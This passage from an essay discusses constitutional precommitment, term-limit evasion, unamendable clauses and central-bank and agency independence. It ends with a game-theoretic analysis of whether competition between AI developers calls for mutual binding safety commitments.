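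Waluchow also needs to explain why judges who develop rights are not just following their own opinions. His answer, which Stoljar (2009) examines in *Waluchow on Moral Opinions and Moral Commitments*, is that judges can enforce a community's real commitments against its passing opinions. He compares the community to a drunk man who demands his car keys. The man knows that drunk driving violates his own deepest convictions, so friends who keep the keys from him are respecting his genuine wishes. For Waluchow, a genuine wish must be sincere, well informed and consistent with the person's settled values.

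Waluchow then imagines a country called Demos, which is committed to treating everyone as equals. A majority there wants to forbid a minority, the Venusians, from using the only language they speak. Some of the majority are afraid of the Venusians, some are prejudiced, and some do not realise or do not care how much harm the law would do. He thinks a legislator or judge may disregard the majority's wish because it conflicts with the country's commitment to equality.

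Stoljar objects that several of these voters are not like the drunk man. Fear and ignorance can cloud a person's judgement, but a sober, well-informed voter may still be indifferent to the Venusians. That indifference is a moral failing, and a judge who calls the voter's wish inauthentic is condemning it as unjust. Stoljar thinks such a view of authentic choice is defensible. But it relies on the contested moral judgements that Waluchow hoped to avoid, so critics like Waldron have no reason to accept it.

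The distinction can also protect bad commitments. Waluchow wants judges to look at the morality that actually explains a community's laws, and he recognises that much South African law in the early twentieth century presupposed racist norms. A judge who enforced a commitment to those norms against a more generous majority would be blocking a better judgment than the one behind the commitment.

### How a rule was adopted

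Other defenders of entrenchment appeal to how a people adopted its constitution. González-Ricoy discusses Ackerman's version, in which citizens at rare moments debate fundamental questions at length and reach broad agreement. Between these moments, most citizens pay little attention, and politicians bargain over ordinary laws. By entrenching rights, citizens protect the results of their most careful thinking from this later bargaining. Waldron objects that a democratic vote does not make its result democratic, since a people might vote for a dictatorship.

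González-Ricoy thinks Waldron is right about political rights, such as the right to vote. The Allies largely imposed Japan's 1947 constitution, but it still gave the Japanese a democratic electoral system. For rights that do not shape the form of government, González-Ricoy argues that how they were adopted is mainly what matters. He counts Italy's ban on nuclear energy as democratic because Italians chose it by referendum, and Japan's constitutional ban on forced marriage as undemocratic because the Allies imposed it.

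This saves part of the argument from self-binding, though the line between the two kinds of right is hard to draw. González-Ricoy grants that a woman who cannot refuse a marriage may not be free to act politically either, in which case the ban on forced marriage supports democracy whoever wrote it. He also explains only when a right is democratic, which is a separate question from whether it is a good rule or may bind people who were too young to vote on it. On that last point, Jefferson would have had even the most carefully debated amendment expire after nineteen years.

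Rothwell argues that a real commitment need not be self-imposed, because whether people are committed is often outside their control. Critics and defenders both assume that it must be. Critics say that citizens did not choose their constitution, so it cannot be their commitment, and defenders look for some roundabout way in which citizens did choose it. On her view, Elster mistook the conditions under which a rational individual binds herself for the conditions for commitment in general, which is a different mistake from the one he admitted.

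People have obligations to parents and siblings they never chose, which gives Rothwell's view some support. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Waluchow quotes, makes a similar point about old constitutions. He argues that they are valid because they are part of their countries' practices, not because of who wrote them, as long as they stay within moral limits. If this is right, Seip's remark is a weaker objection than it seemed, because a rule may commit people even if others imposed it. But an imposed rule may also be oppressive, so if we stop asking whether people chose a rule for themselves, we need another way to tell which inherited rules deserve to hold.

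### Which Ulysses should the crew trust?

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc starts his 2026 essay *Ulysses Unbound*, which shares its title with Elster's book, with a question he often asks his students: How do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? He is their captain both when he asks to be tied up and when he asks to be released. A captain's latest order normally replaces his earlier ones, so the crew cannot simply assume that the first order counts.

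In Homer, the crew have a better reason than that to keep Ulysses tied up. He predicted that he would ask to be freed, so his request confirms what he told them and gives them no new reason to release him. They can refuse without deciding whether the Sirens' wisdom is worth dying for, as long as they recognise that a man listening to the song is in a bad position to judge. In Spinoza's retelling, Ulysses thanks them afterwards.

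If a constitution is to bind people who did not make it, its defenders should be able to give a later majority a reason to trust the earlier judgement. The majority must be able to accept that reason without first changing its mind about the matter in dispute. Telling the majority that its policy is wrong is not enough, because it disagrees. But it can see that legislators who vote to postpone an election have a personal stake in the result. Israelis of any party, including those who think a particular extension wise, could accept this as a reason to require 80 votes to extend the Knesset's term.

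The standard is what a majority *could* accept, because no commitment would hold if people had to agree with it at the moment of temptation. A judge could abuse this standard by deciding that a reasonable majority would accept whatever the judge already believes. Stoljar's objection to Waluchow applies here too. One safeguard is to ask whether the majority would rely on the same reason if its opponents were in power. For example, a party that would protest if its rivals postponed an election already accepts the reason it should not postpone one itself.

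The case for the earlier judgement can weaken with time. Ulysses loses his judgement only while the Sirens sing, and he knows beforehand nearly everything that matters. Framers may be trying to guide people who will know things the framers could not have foreseen. Their successors also seldom get a clear moment afterwards to thank or blame them. One exception came in 1988, when the US Congress apologised for interning Japanese Americans during the Second World War and blamed racial prejudice and wartime hysteria. But the apology came more than forty years later, and the Supreme Court had upheld the order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944.

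The essay is based on Pelc's November 2025 lecture. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, describes leaders tempted to print money before an election, impose tariffs to please lobbies or stir up a majority against a minority. In the first two cases, the leader is tempted to act against the citizens' interests, so a later majority could easily welcome a constitutional limit. The third is harder, because the majority may share the passion that the limit is meant to restrain.

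### A right to vote and a ban on reactors

Article 44 of Japan's 1947 constitution forbids taking away anyone's vote because of sex, education, property or income, among other things. If a rule needed good origins to bind people, Article 44 would not be binding, since it came from an occupying power. Jefferson thought constitutions expire after 19 years, so on his view it lapsed in 1966. Suppose a later majority wanted to limit the vote to people with university degrees. They might sincerely believe that educated voters choose better policies, and they might not be acting in panic.

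The graduates could still accept one reason for keeping the old rule. By changing it, they would be choosing who could vote against them at the next election, and the people they excluded could not vote to reverse the decision. They would object to this if graduates were in the minority and their opponents proposed to exclude them. This reason does not depend on the wisdom of the Allies or on any view about how well graduates vote, so it justifies distrusting a later majority on this question even when its members are sober and well meaning.

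The general importance of voting does not justify entrenching every detail of an electoral system. Japan lowered its voting age from 20 to 18 in 2016 without amending the constitution, which guarantees the vote to adults but leaves the age to ordinary law. González-Ricoy describes a harder case from Spain, which in 2002 allowed courts to ban parties linked to terrorism. The Supreme Court then outlawed Batasuna, a Basque separatist party with roughly 200,000 voters. Some Spaniards thought the ban disenfranchised those voters, while others thought it protected democracy from its enemies. A constitution that permanently settled whether such parties can be banned would need a better reason than the general importance of voting.

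In 1978 Austrian voters narrowly rejected opening a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and parliament then banned nuclear power by ordinary law. In 1999 parliament put the ban into the constitution, so lifting it takes two-thirds of the votes in the lower house. Suppose that a later majority wants reactors in order to burn less gas. Its position would not make its judgement worse than the 1999 majority's. Cheap electricity may have tempted it, but it may also know more about reactor safety or climate change. Allowing reactors would not let it choose its own voters, and its opponents could campaign to close the reactors again.

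The best reason for the ban on reactors is that radioactive waste will burden people who cannot vote yet, much like the debts that worried Jefferson. A majority that wanted reactors could accept this reason, since it would not want to inherit someone else's waste. But the reason supports a rule against opening reactors without a safe place for their waste, not a ban on all reactors, especially since burning gas leaves a lasting burden too.

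Italy kept its ban on nuclear power out of its constitution. The 1987 vote took place a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster. A defender of nuclear power could say that the disaster had distorted voters' judgment, as the Sirens' song distorted Ulysses's. An opponent could answer that it had taught them something about the risk. Because the policy remained ordinary law, no court had to decide who was right. When Silvio Berlusconi's government moved to bring nuclear power back, opponents forced another referendum, and voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. The second vote came 24 years after the first, longer than the 19 years Jefferson would have allowed.

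## Do entrenched constitutional rules hold, and do they keep politics open?

About half of national constitutions end within nineteen years, the term after which Jefferson wanted them to expire, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. Their earlier study, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), traced 792 constitutions that independent countries had adopted since 1789. By 2006 governments had replaced 518 and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. The average constitution lasted 17 years, and only about one in five could be expected to last fifty years.

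Constitutions last an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The legal scholar Richard Albert, whom Leviton interviewed in *Made to Be Broken*, gives an average of 43 years for democracies.

In these data, a constitution ends when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. This test is clear, but it doesn't measure whether the constitution restrained anyone. Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Pinochet commissioned to give his dictatorship a legal form, outlived the dictatorship because later governments amended it heavily. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions after 1844 and had authoritarian rule under most of them.

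### Why flexible constitutions may last longer

Elkins and colleagues consider a president or prime minister who wants more power than the constitution allows. She can obey, get the text amended or reinterpreted, or throw the constitution out. Wars and coups make obedience less attractive, while the prospect of resistance makes it more attractive. But people resist only if they expect others to join in, since anyone who stands up to a government alone will probably lose. A written rule helps them act together by settling in advance what counts as a breach. If the leader will not obey, an easy amendment procedure gives her a reason to change the constitution instead of discarding it.

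To test this, the researchers needed to know how hard each constitution was to amend. They estimated how much each feature of the procedure, such as the size of the majority or the number of bodies that must agree, changed the chance of an amendment in a given year, after allowing for other influences. They then scored each constitution on its procedure alone. They could not rely on a count of amendments, because the pressures that lead countries to amend a constitution also lead them to replace it.

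A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was harder to amend by the same amount. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be about 0.7 per cent a year for the first and 4 per cent for the second. Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review laws, and where voters or an elected convention had ratified the text, though ratification made a difference only in democracies.

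The gap between 70 and 13 per cent is hard to interpret because countries choose their own amendment rules. Parties that fear each other may insist on vetoes, where more trusting parties would accept an easier procedure. Countries with fearful parties would then have both rigid constitutions and the crises that destroy them. Elkins and colleagues allowed for wealth, ethnic division, war, coups and the level of democracy, but they had no measure of trust between parties when the constitution was written. Some of the gap may therefore come from the politics that produced the rule.

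Easy amendment may also tempt leaders to remove limits they would otherwise have obeyed. Figures on how long constitutions survive don't measure this, because a constitution can stay in force after a limit is removed. In March 2018, for example, China's legislature removed the constitution's two-term limit on the presidency with 2,958 of 2,964 votes.

At its best, an easily amended constitution lets the people it excluded become voters, as Norway's did. Ginsburg and Melton (2014) report in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions have lasted 100 years. Norway's dates from 1814, and its parliament has made 316 amendments to it in 67 different years. The original text limited the vote mainly to property owners and civil servants and barred Jews from the country. Amendments admitted Jews in 1851 and gave the vote to nearly all men over 25 in 1898 and to women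 on the same terms in 1913.

Yet Norway's procedure is not especially easy. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in parliament, the most common threshold in the world, and an election must take place between the proposal and the vote. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that the formal rule predicts constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", or how acceptable people find it to amend the constitution. They measured this by how often a country had amended its previous constitution.

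*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* discusses a strange result that this measure of amendment culture gives for the United States. The country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, so the United States appears to have almost no amendment culture, based on a few years in the 1780s. Countries also tend to keep their old amendment rule when they adopt a new constitution, so the measure of culture may include some of the rule's effect.

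Even so, the amendment rule does not fully explain how often a constitution is amended. One ranking covered in the same article places Germany and Japan among the countries whose constitutions are hardest to amend. Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times since 1949, while Japan did not amend its own in the first 75 years. A country that copies a two-thirds requirement from abroad may therefore find that amendment becomes routine or almost impossible.

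In *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, a study of Latin America since 1978, Negretto argues that countries there are likely to replace constitutions that concentrate power, as well as rigid ones. When the winner of an election gets nearly all the power, the losers have little reason to keep the constitution. The next winner also has little reason to keep it if it was written to suit someone else.

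### Rights with an organisation behind them

A constitution can last while governments ignore much of it. National constitutions now contain far more rights than they once did. A country near the bottom of the range had 4 in 1946, while one near the bottom in 2016 had 24, according to Chilton and Versteeg in *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*. They asked whether governments behave better once a right is in the constitution, using data from 194 countries between 1946 and 2016 on eight rights, including free speech, education and freedom from torture.

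Their treatment of the right to form trade unions shows the method. They first compared countries that have the right with countries that lack it, which is weak evidence because the two groups differ in many other ways. They then compared each country that adopted the right in the five years before and the five years after. Next they added a control group of countries that had not changed their constitutions on this point in the same years. Finally, they adjusted for other events that might have affected both the constitution and the treatment of workers. Unions did better after a country adopted the right, while conditions in the control group slowly worsened.

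Chilton and Versteeg found similar improvements for other rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form political parties, but little change for individual rights. Their earlier study of six political rights, *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), had proposed that organisational rights fare better because they create bodies with the means and motive to defend them. A union has members, money and lawyers and can strike, while someone being tortured in a police cell has no such means of defence.

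Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that their regressions cannot establish causation. A union movement strong enough to defend a right may also have been strong enough to get it into the constitution, in which case the text itself did less to protect the right. Their case studies suggest that organisations use the text, for example by rallying supporters around it. The pattern also resembles Stasavage's account of British debt, in which the promise to repay became reliable once a party of creditors had secured power.

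### Presidents who want another term

Presidential term limits help keep decisions reversible because they force a governing party to face voters without its incumbent. In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins call these limits precommitments, through which a people gives up the power to keep a leader it may come to like. Term limits are unusually easy to enforce in one respect, because anyone can count a president's terms.

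In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied every country with a presidential term limit from 2000 to August 2018. They found 234 occasions in 106 countries when a president's last permitted term was due to end, and 60 attempts to evade the limit. Among presidents who reached the end of their term, about a third tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did.

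| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Install a successor the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Have the limit reinterpreted, usually by a court | 6 | 5 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. The limit had some force, since even those who censored the press and jailed opponents wanted a legal basis for staying in office, but two-thirds of the presidents found one.

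Most of the failures were attempts at amendment, and public resistance usually stopped them. Protesters set fire to the parliament buildings in Burkina Faso and Paraguay. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to halt an attempt in the whole period, when it prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. A court in Niger tried to stop an attempt but failed. Courts helped with 30 per cent of the successful attempts to stay in office.

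Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents of a president who tries to stay past a term limit may do better to build a broad movement than to rely on judges. The evidence only partly supports this, because large crowds may form mainly against presidents whose own allies are already deserting them, and presidents may never ask a court that everyone expects to refuse. Most presidents in the data did not try to stay past their limit, and nobody can tell how many would have tried to stay in office without one.

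The table suggests that amendment fails more often because it is a public act. A formal proposal has a date and a text, which give parties, unions and churches something to oppose together, whereas a court ruling can come with little warning. A demanding amendment procedure may therefore protect a limit as much by being slow and visible as by requiring a large majority.

The kind of limit may also matter. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that presidents are more likely to leave if they may return after sitting out a term. An ambitious president then has something to lose by breaking the rule, and rivals have time to grow stronger while he is out of office. On this view, the American limit is a poor model because it bars a two-term president from ever being elected again. However, El Salvador had the kind of limit they recommend.

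### Clauses that nobody may amend

El Salvador also had an unamendable clause. For *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 past and present constitutions and found such clauses in 17 per cent of those adopted before 1945, 27 per cent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 54 per cent of those from 1989 to 2013. Many of the recent clauses belong to new or unstable democracies, so a simple comparison of lifespans would make them look worse than they are.

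Article 248 of El Salvador's 1983 constitution barred any amendment concerning "alternation" in the presidency. It required two successive legislatures to approve any other amendment, the second by a two-thirds majority. President Nayib Bukele took office in 2019 and won a large legislative majority in 2021. On its first day the new assembly dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and appointed others. Four months later the new judges ruled that a president could serve a second consecutive term, though the constitution had until then been read as forbidding it. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote.

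In January 2025, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies, who held 57 of the 60 seats in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly, completed a change to Article 248 of the constitution. It allowed three-quarters of a single legislature to amend the constitution without waiting for an election. On 31 July 2025 they used the new procedure to abolish limits on re-election and lengthen the presidential term from five years to six. The assembly debated and passed the amendment within a day.

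If alternation only requires that voters may choose someone else, as a defender of the change could argue, then the clause adds no protection beyond ordinary elections. The clause failed because the assembly first replaced the judges who could have enforced it, then removed the delay that would have given voters a say. Israel's 80-vote rule on Jerusalem could also be undone in steps.

Honduras's 1982 constitution banned presidents from ever serving again, made the ban unamendable, and immediately removed from office any official who proposed changing it. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a public poll on whether to call a constituent assembly. His opponents said that he wanted a second term, which he denied, and the army put him on a plane to Costa Rica. Supporters of the coup justified it by citing the ban, which was meant to guarantee peaceful changes of president. In 2015 the Supreme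 Court's constitutional chamber set the ban aside, partly because it found that the ban violated the rights of would-be candidates and the free speech of anyone who wanted to discuss it. President Juan Orlando Hernández then won a second term in a disputed election in 2017.

Making it an offence to discuss a rule also removes the best way to find out whether the rule is a mistake. Sincere opponents of the rule then have only a friendly court or force, the same options as people who want to stay in power.

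Germany's Article 79(3), which protects human dignity, democracy and the federal structure, is the usual example of success. It has stood since 1949, and the Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment for violating it. The court came closest in 1970, when it upheld an amendment allowing secret surveillance without review by a judge, with three of its eight members dissenting. But Germany has had a stable party system and a strong economy for most of that time, and no government with a two-thirds majority has tried to abolish elections. The clause may have discouraged such attempts, or it may be that no government would have made them anyway.

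German legislators seem to have thought their constitutional court needed more protection. Much of its structure long rested on ordinary law, which a simple majority could change. In December 2024, after seeing governments in Poland and Hungary take control of their courts, parliament wrote the number of judges and their twelve-year terms into the constitution. The amendment protects the court that enforces the constitution, which El Salvador's clause did not do.

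Indian judges created an unamendable core although the constitution had no clause providing for one. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". Two years later Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency, suspended elections and had parliament amend the constitution to stop courts from reviewing her disputed election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment, though it upheld her election on other grounds. In 1976 it also accepted that the government could detain people without letting them challenge their detention in court.

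The basic structure doctrine thus held at some points and not at others, and voters rather than judges removed Indira Gandhi, in the election she called in 1977. Judges have also used the doctrine to keep control of their own appointments. In 2015 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down an amendment, passed almost unanimously by parliament, that would have given politicians and other outsiders a part in choosing judges. The majority thought judicial independence required this. A critic could reply that only judges can define the basic structure, and that they had defined it to include their own power of appointment.

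The US Constitution's unamendable protection of the slave trade held until it expired in 1808, though what it protected was evil. South Carolina reopened its trade in 1803, and ships brought in tens of thousands of Africans before the deadline. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. Jefferson, who signed the law as president, had earlier argued that laws should expire after nineteen years, almost exactly as long as the protection lasted.

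*Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2017) accepts that a temporary ban on amendment can be justified while support for a new constitution grows, but rejects permanent bans as showing too little faith in later generations. Yet even a temporary ban can protect something that nobody should protect. The ban on amending the US Constitution's slave trade clause did so, although its expiry date limited the harm. Fiji's 2013 constitution is a modern example of constitution makers protecting themselves, because it permanently bars amendment of provisions that grant immunity.

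Entrenching everything has not worked. Carolina's 1669 colonial constitution, which John Locke helped write, was supposed to last forever, but the colony abandoned it within decades. Bolivia's 1828 constitution banned all amendments for ten years, but Bolivians replaced it after three.

### Agencies that a president cannot dismiss at will

Legislators can also entrench an institution without amending the constitution, by giving its leaders fixed terms and allowing the president to dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. A later legislature can repeal this protection, but a president acting alone cannot.

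Most of the evidence comes from central banks. A government that controls interest rates may promise low inflation and then cut rates before an election, which is the kind of time inconsistency that Strotz and Laibson described. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent. They found no relation between independence and economic growth, so the lower inflation did not seem to reduce output.

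A 1992 study of up to 72 countries by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence for central banks went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governments replaced the head of the central bank more often. The economist Adam Posen has argued that independence may not cause low inflation even in industrial countries, because countries with a powerful financial sector that opposes inflation tend to have both low inflation and independent central banks. In Turkey, where the central bank's protection existed mainly on paper, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021 while pressing for lower interest rates, and official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022.

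Courts in the United States long enforced protections against dismissal, but they no longer do so for most agencies. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss, for any reason, members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the six-justice majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that officials who write binding rules, decide cases and sue on the government's behalf use that power, so the president must be able to remove them. The three dissenters answered that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies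 since 1887.

Dozens of other agencies have similar protections and will probably lose them too. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of bodies that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case. The government had asked only to remove her while her lawsuit continued, according to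 Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, so later cases may have to settle how far the protection extends. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only an agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

People who want regulators to answer to voters can welcome the decision, since a newly elected president can now change competition policy at once. The same power would let a president direct regulators against companies that support the opposition. Congress gave these agencies broad authority on the assumption that no president would control them, and now that presidents can, it cannot easily take that authority back. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill to reduce it, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

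Legislators can prepare for this by providing that a power lapses, or passes to another body, if a court strikes down the safeguard attached to it. Congress wrote such a fallback into a deficit-reduction law in 1985 and needed it the following year. The Congressional Research Service also suggests barring an agency from acting without a minimum number of members or a supermajority of them. These rules restrain an agency that a president wants to use, but they don't help when he wants it to do nothing. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board spent most of the year with too few members to decide cases.

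### Rules that last and governments that lose

A constitutional rule can hold for generations without giving the opposition a chance of winning power. Mexico has limited its presidents to a single term since 1917, except for a change in the 1920s to let one former president return. He was assassinated before he could take office again. Elkins and colleagues attribute the limit's survival to the constitution's great legitimacy. Yet Versteeg and colleagues note that the eleven presidents elected between 1938 and 2000 all came from the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which critics accused of buying votes and controlling the media. The term limit kept any one man from staying in office, and it may have helped the party because ambitious members could expect a turn.

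In Honduras, by contrast, the term limit failed in 2015, but the opposition won the presidency in 2021 with Xiomara Castro, Zelaya's wife, as its candidate. Parties could still organise, and votes against the government were counted.

Comparative studies give some evidence that constitutional rules last longer when the public helps adopt them and when other parts of the constitution can change without a crisis. They also give some evidence that rules restrain leaders better when a breach is easy to recognise and when the people it would harm are already organised. The cases indicate that a rule is only as secure as its enforcers and the procedure for amending it, and that a waiting period protects opponents only if it includes an election they could win. This case evidence comes from a handful of countries, and El Salvador's voters might have approved the 2025 amendment even if they had been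 asked.

None of these features helps much if the government counts the votes. The government controlled Mexico's elections until 1996, when the parties agreed to amend the constitution to make the federal electoral institute fully independent. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. A financial crisis had already made the party unpopular, so the reform was not the only cause, but the party had kept both through earlier crises.

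## Does competition between AI developers call for binding rules?

AI developers, like Mexico's parties in 1996, may need a rule that binds them all. A developer that wants to be careful may fear that less careful rivals will overtake it, and a limit it sets only for itself does not slow them down.

### How competition erodes values

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe starts from the fear that companies or countries racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety. He points out that the same reasoning applies to anything people value. If keeping a value makes a competitor less likely to win, those who give it up gain an advantage, and the others must follow or fall behind. He calls the resulting loss value erosion. His examples from today's global economy are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. He fears that in the long run, the countries,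 companies or AI systems that spread most successfully could be ones that lock in bad values.

Competition can produce this outcome even if nobody wants it. Dafoe later became director of frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he discussed an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

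Yet competition often makes products safer. Parents pay extra for a better child seat, and carmakers advertise their crash-test results. Dafoe's examples are also open to doubt. Governments have done much of the damage to privacy, often under little competitive pressure, and many people have willingly given up privacy for cheaper services.

This objection limits Dafoe's argument but does not defeat it. Competition rewards the kinds of safety that buyers notice and will pay for, and puts other kinds at risk. When Ford offered seat belts as an optional extra in the 1950s, only about 2 per cent of buyers chose them. Buyers have even less reason to pay for safety when a product mainly endangers other people. A company that uses an AI model to write software will pay for one that doesn't delete its files. It will pay much less for precautions against a disaster that would harm everyone, since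 its own purchase would hardly change the risk.

Erosion can happen even when the competitors bear all the risk themselves. An athlete may take a dangerous drug to keep up with others who take it. If they all do, nobody gains an advantage and they all damage their health.

### Tying up one captain

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected his own judgement to fail. A careful developer, though, may still be thinking clearly when it decides to speed up, because the pressure comes from its rivals. If it commits to staying slow, it may lose customers and investors to them, and they may build the dangerous system anyway, since its commitment does not bind them.

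Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or go fast. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with A's value first.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each gain 1 by going fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both were careful. As with Hume's farmers, only one of the four outcomes is reachable.

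A unilateral commitment, a limit that one competitor accepts alone, leaves that developer worse off. If A binds itself to be careful, B still goes fast, and A gets 1 instead of 2. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, loosened a policy of this kind in 2026.) A mutual commitment binds all the competitors. If each developer loses 1.5 as a penalty for going fast, being careful gives it 3 rather than 2.5 when its rival is careful, and 1 rather than 0.5 when its rival goes fast. Both are therefore careful and get 3, and neither is penalized. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be above 2.

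In his interview, Dafoe gives Japan as an example of a country that held back alone. He says its Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms, but it did stay out of the contest for military technology for about two hundred years, until the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships in 1853 and demonstrated his cannon. Japan could wait that long largely because it was an island. AI developers lack that kind of protection from their rivals because they compete for the same customers.

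### Promises that depend on the rival

A developer can also promise to be careful for as long as its rival is. If A makes this promise and B believes it, B no longer expects to get 4 by going fast while A is careful. B would get 3 for being careful and 2 for going fast, so it is careful. A doesn't need to bind itself to go fast if B does, because that is already its best response. But it does need some way to guarantee that it will stay careful if B does, since it could gain 1 by going fast instead.

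The arrangement also depends on how soon A would notice that B had cheated. If A finds out a quarter of the way through the race, B gets 4 for a quarter of the time and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.5, so it would have done better to keep its word. If A finds out only three-quarters of the way through, B averages 3.5 and does better by cheating, while A averages only 1.25. With these payoffs, the arrangement works only if A can detect cheating before the halfway point.

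Two AI executives have expressed interest in a bargain like this. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Their answers do not fit the game above, the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would rather go fast while its rival is careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* both reject it as a picture of the AI race. Whether it fits depends largely on the size of the shared danger. Suppose the danger lowers each developer's payoff by 1.5 whenever at least one of them goes fast. If the rival is careful, going fast is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from also being careful.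 If the rival goes fast, going fast is still better, because it is worth 0.5 and being careful is worth −0.5. Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does, so they need assurance that the other will be careful more than they need punishment for going fast.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leader has gone. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if its rival were standing still. If they take long enough to find out, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain in the model. Faster detection rules out an endless race but tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

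Firms may also suspect that a rival would never stop. In a version of the model where stopping immediately would be best for both, firms that trust each other very little always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race. Better monitoring can make matters worse here, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research catches up. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and they can hold back without government intervention. Holding back is harder when firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. A disclosure rule could therefore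 slow a race without directly limiting the pace of development.

An earlier model, *Racing to the precipice*, suggests the opposite, because teams that knew more about each other took greater risks. But each team chose its precautions only once, so none could reward a rival's restraint. Information seems to help most when developers can still respond to it.

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. So even if they hold back voluntarily, they may accept more danger than the public would.

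### Why more developers may mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between any number of firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe ("doom"). Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to be first, and safety, which makes doom less likely.

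They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. To see why, consider a much simpler race in which all firms have equal budgets and each wants only to be first with a safe AGI. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe is the share of its own budget that it spends on safety. Spending on safety helps it only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more firms. Two firms will each spend a third of their budgets on speed, three will spend 40 per cent, and five will spend 44 per cent. The chance that the first AGI is safe therefore falls from 67 per cent with two firms to 60 per cent with three and 56 per cent with five.

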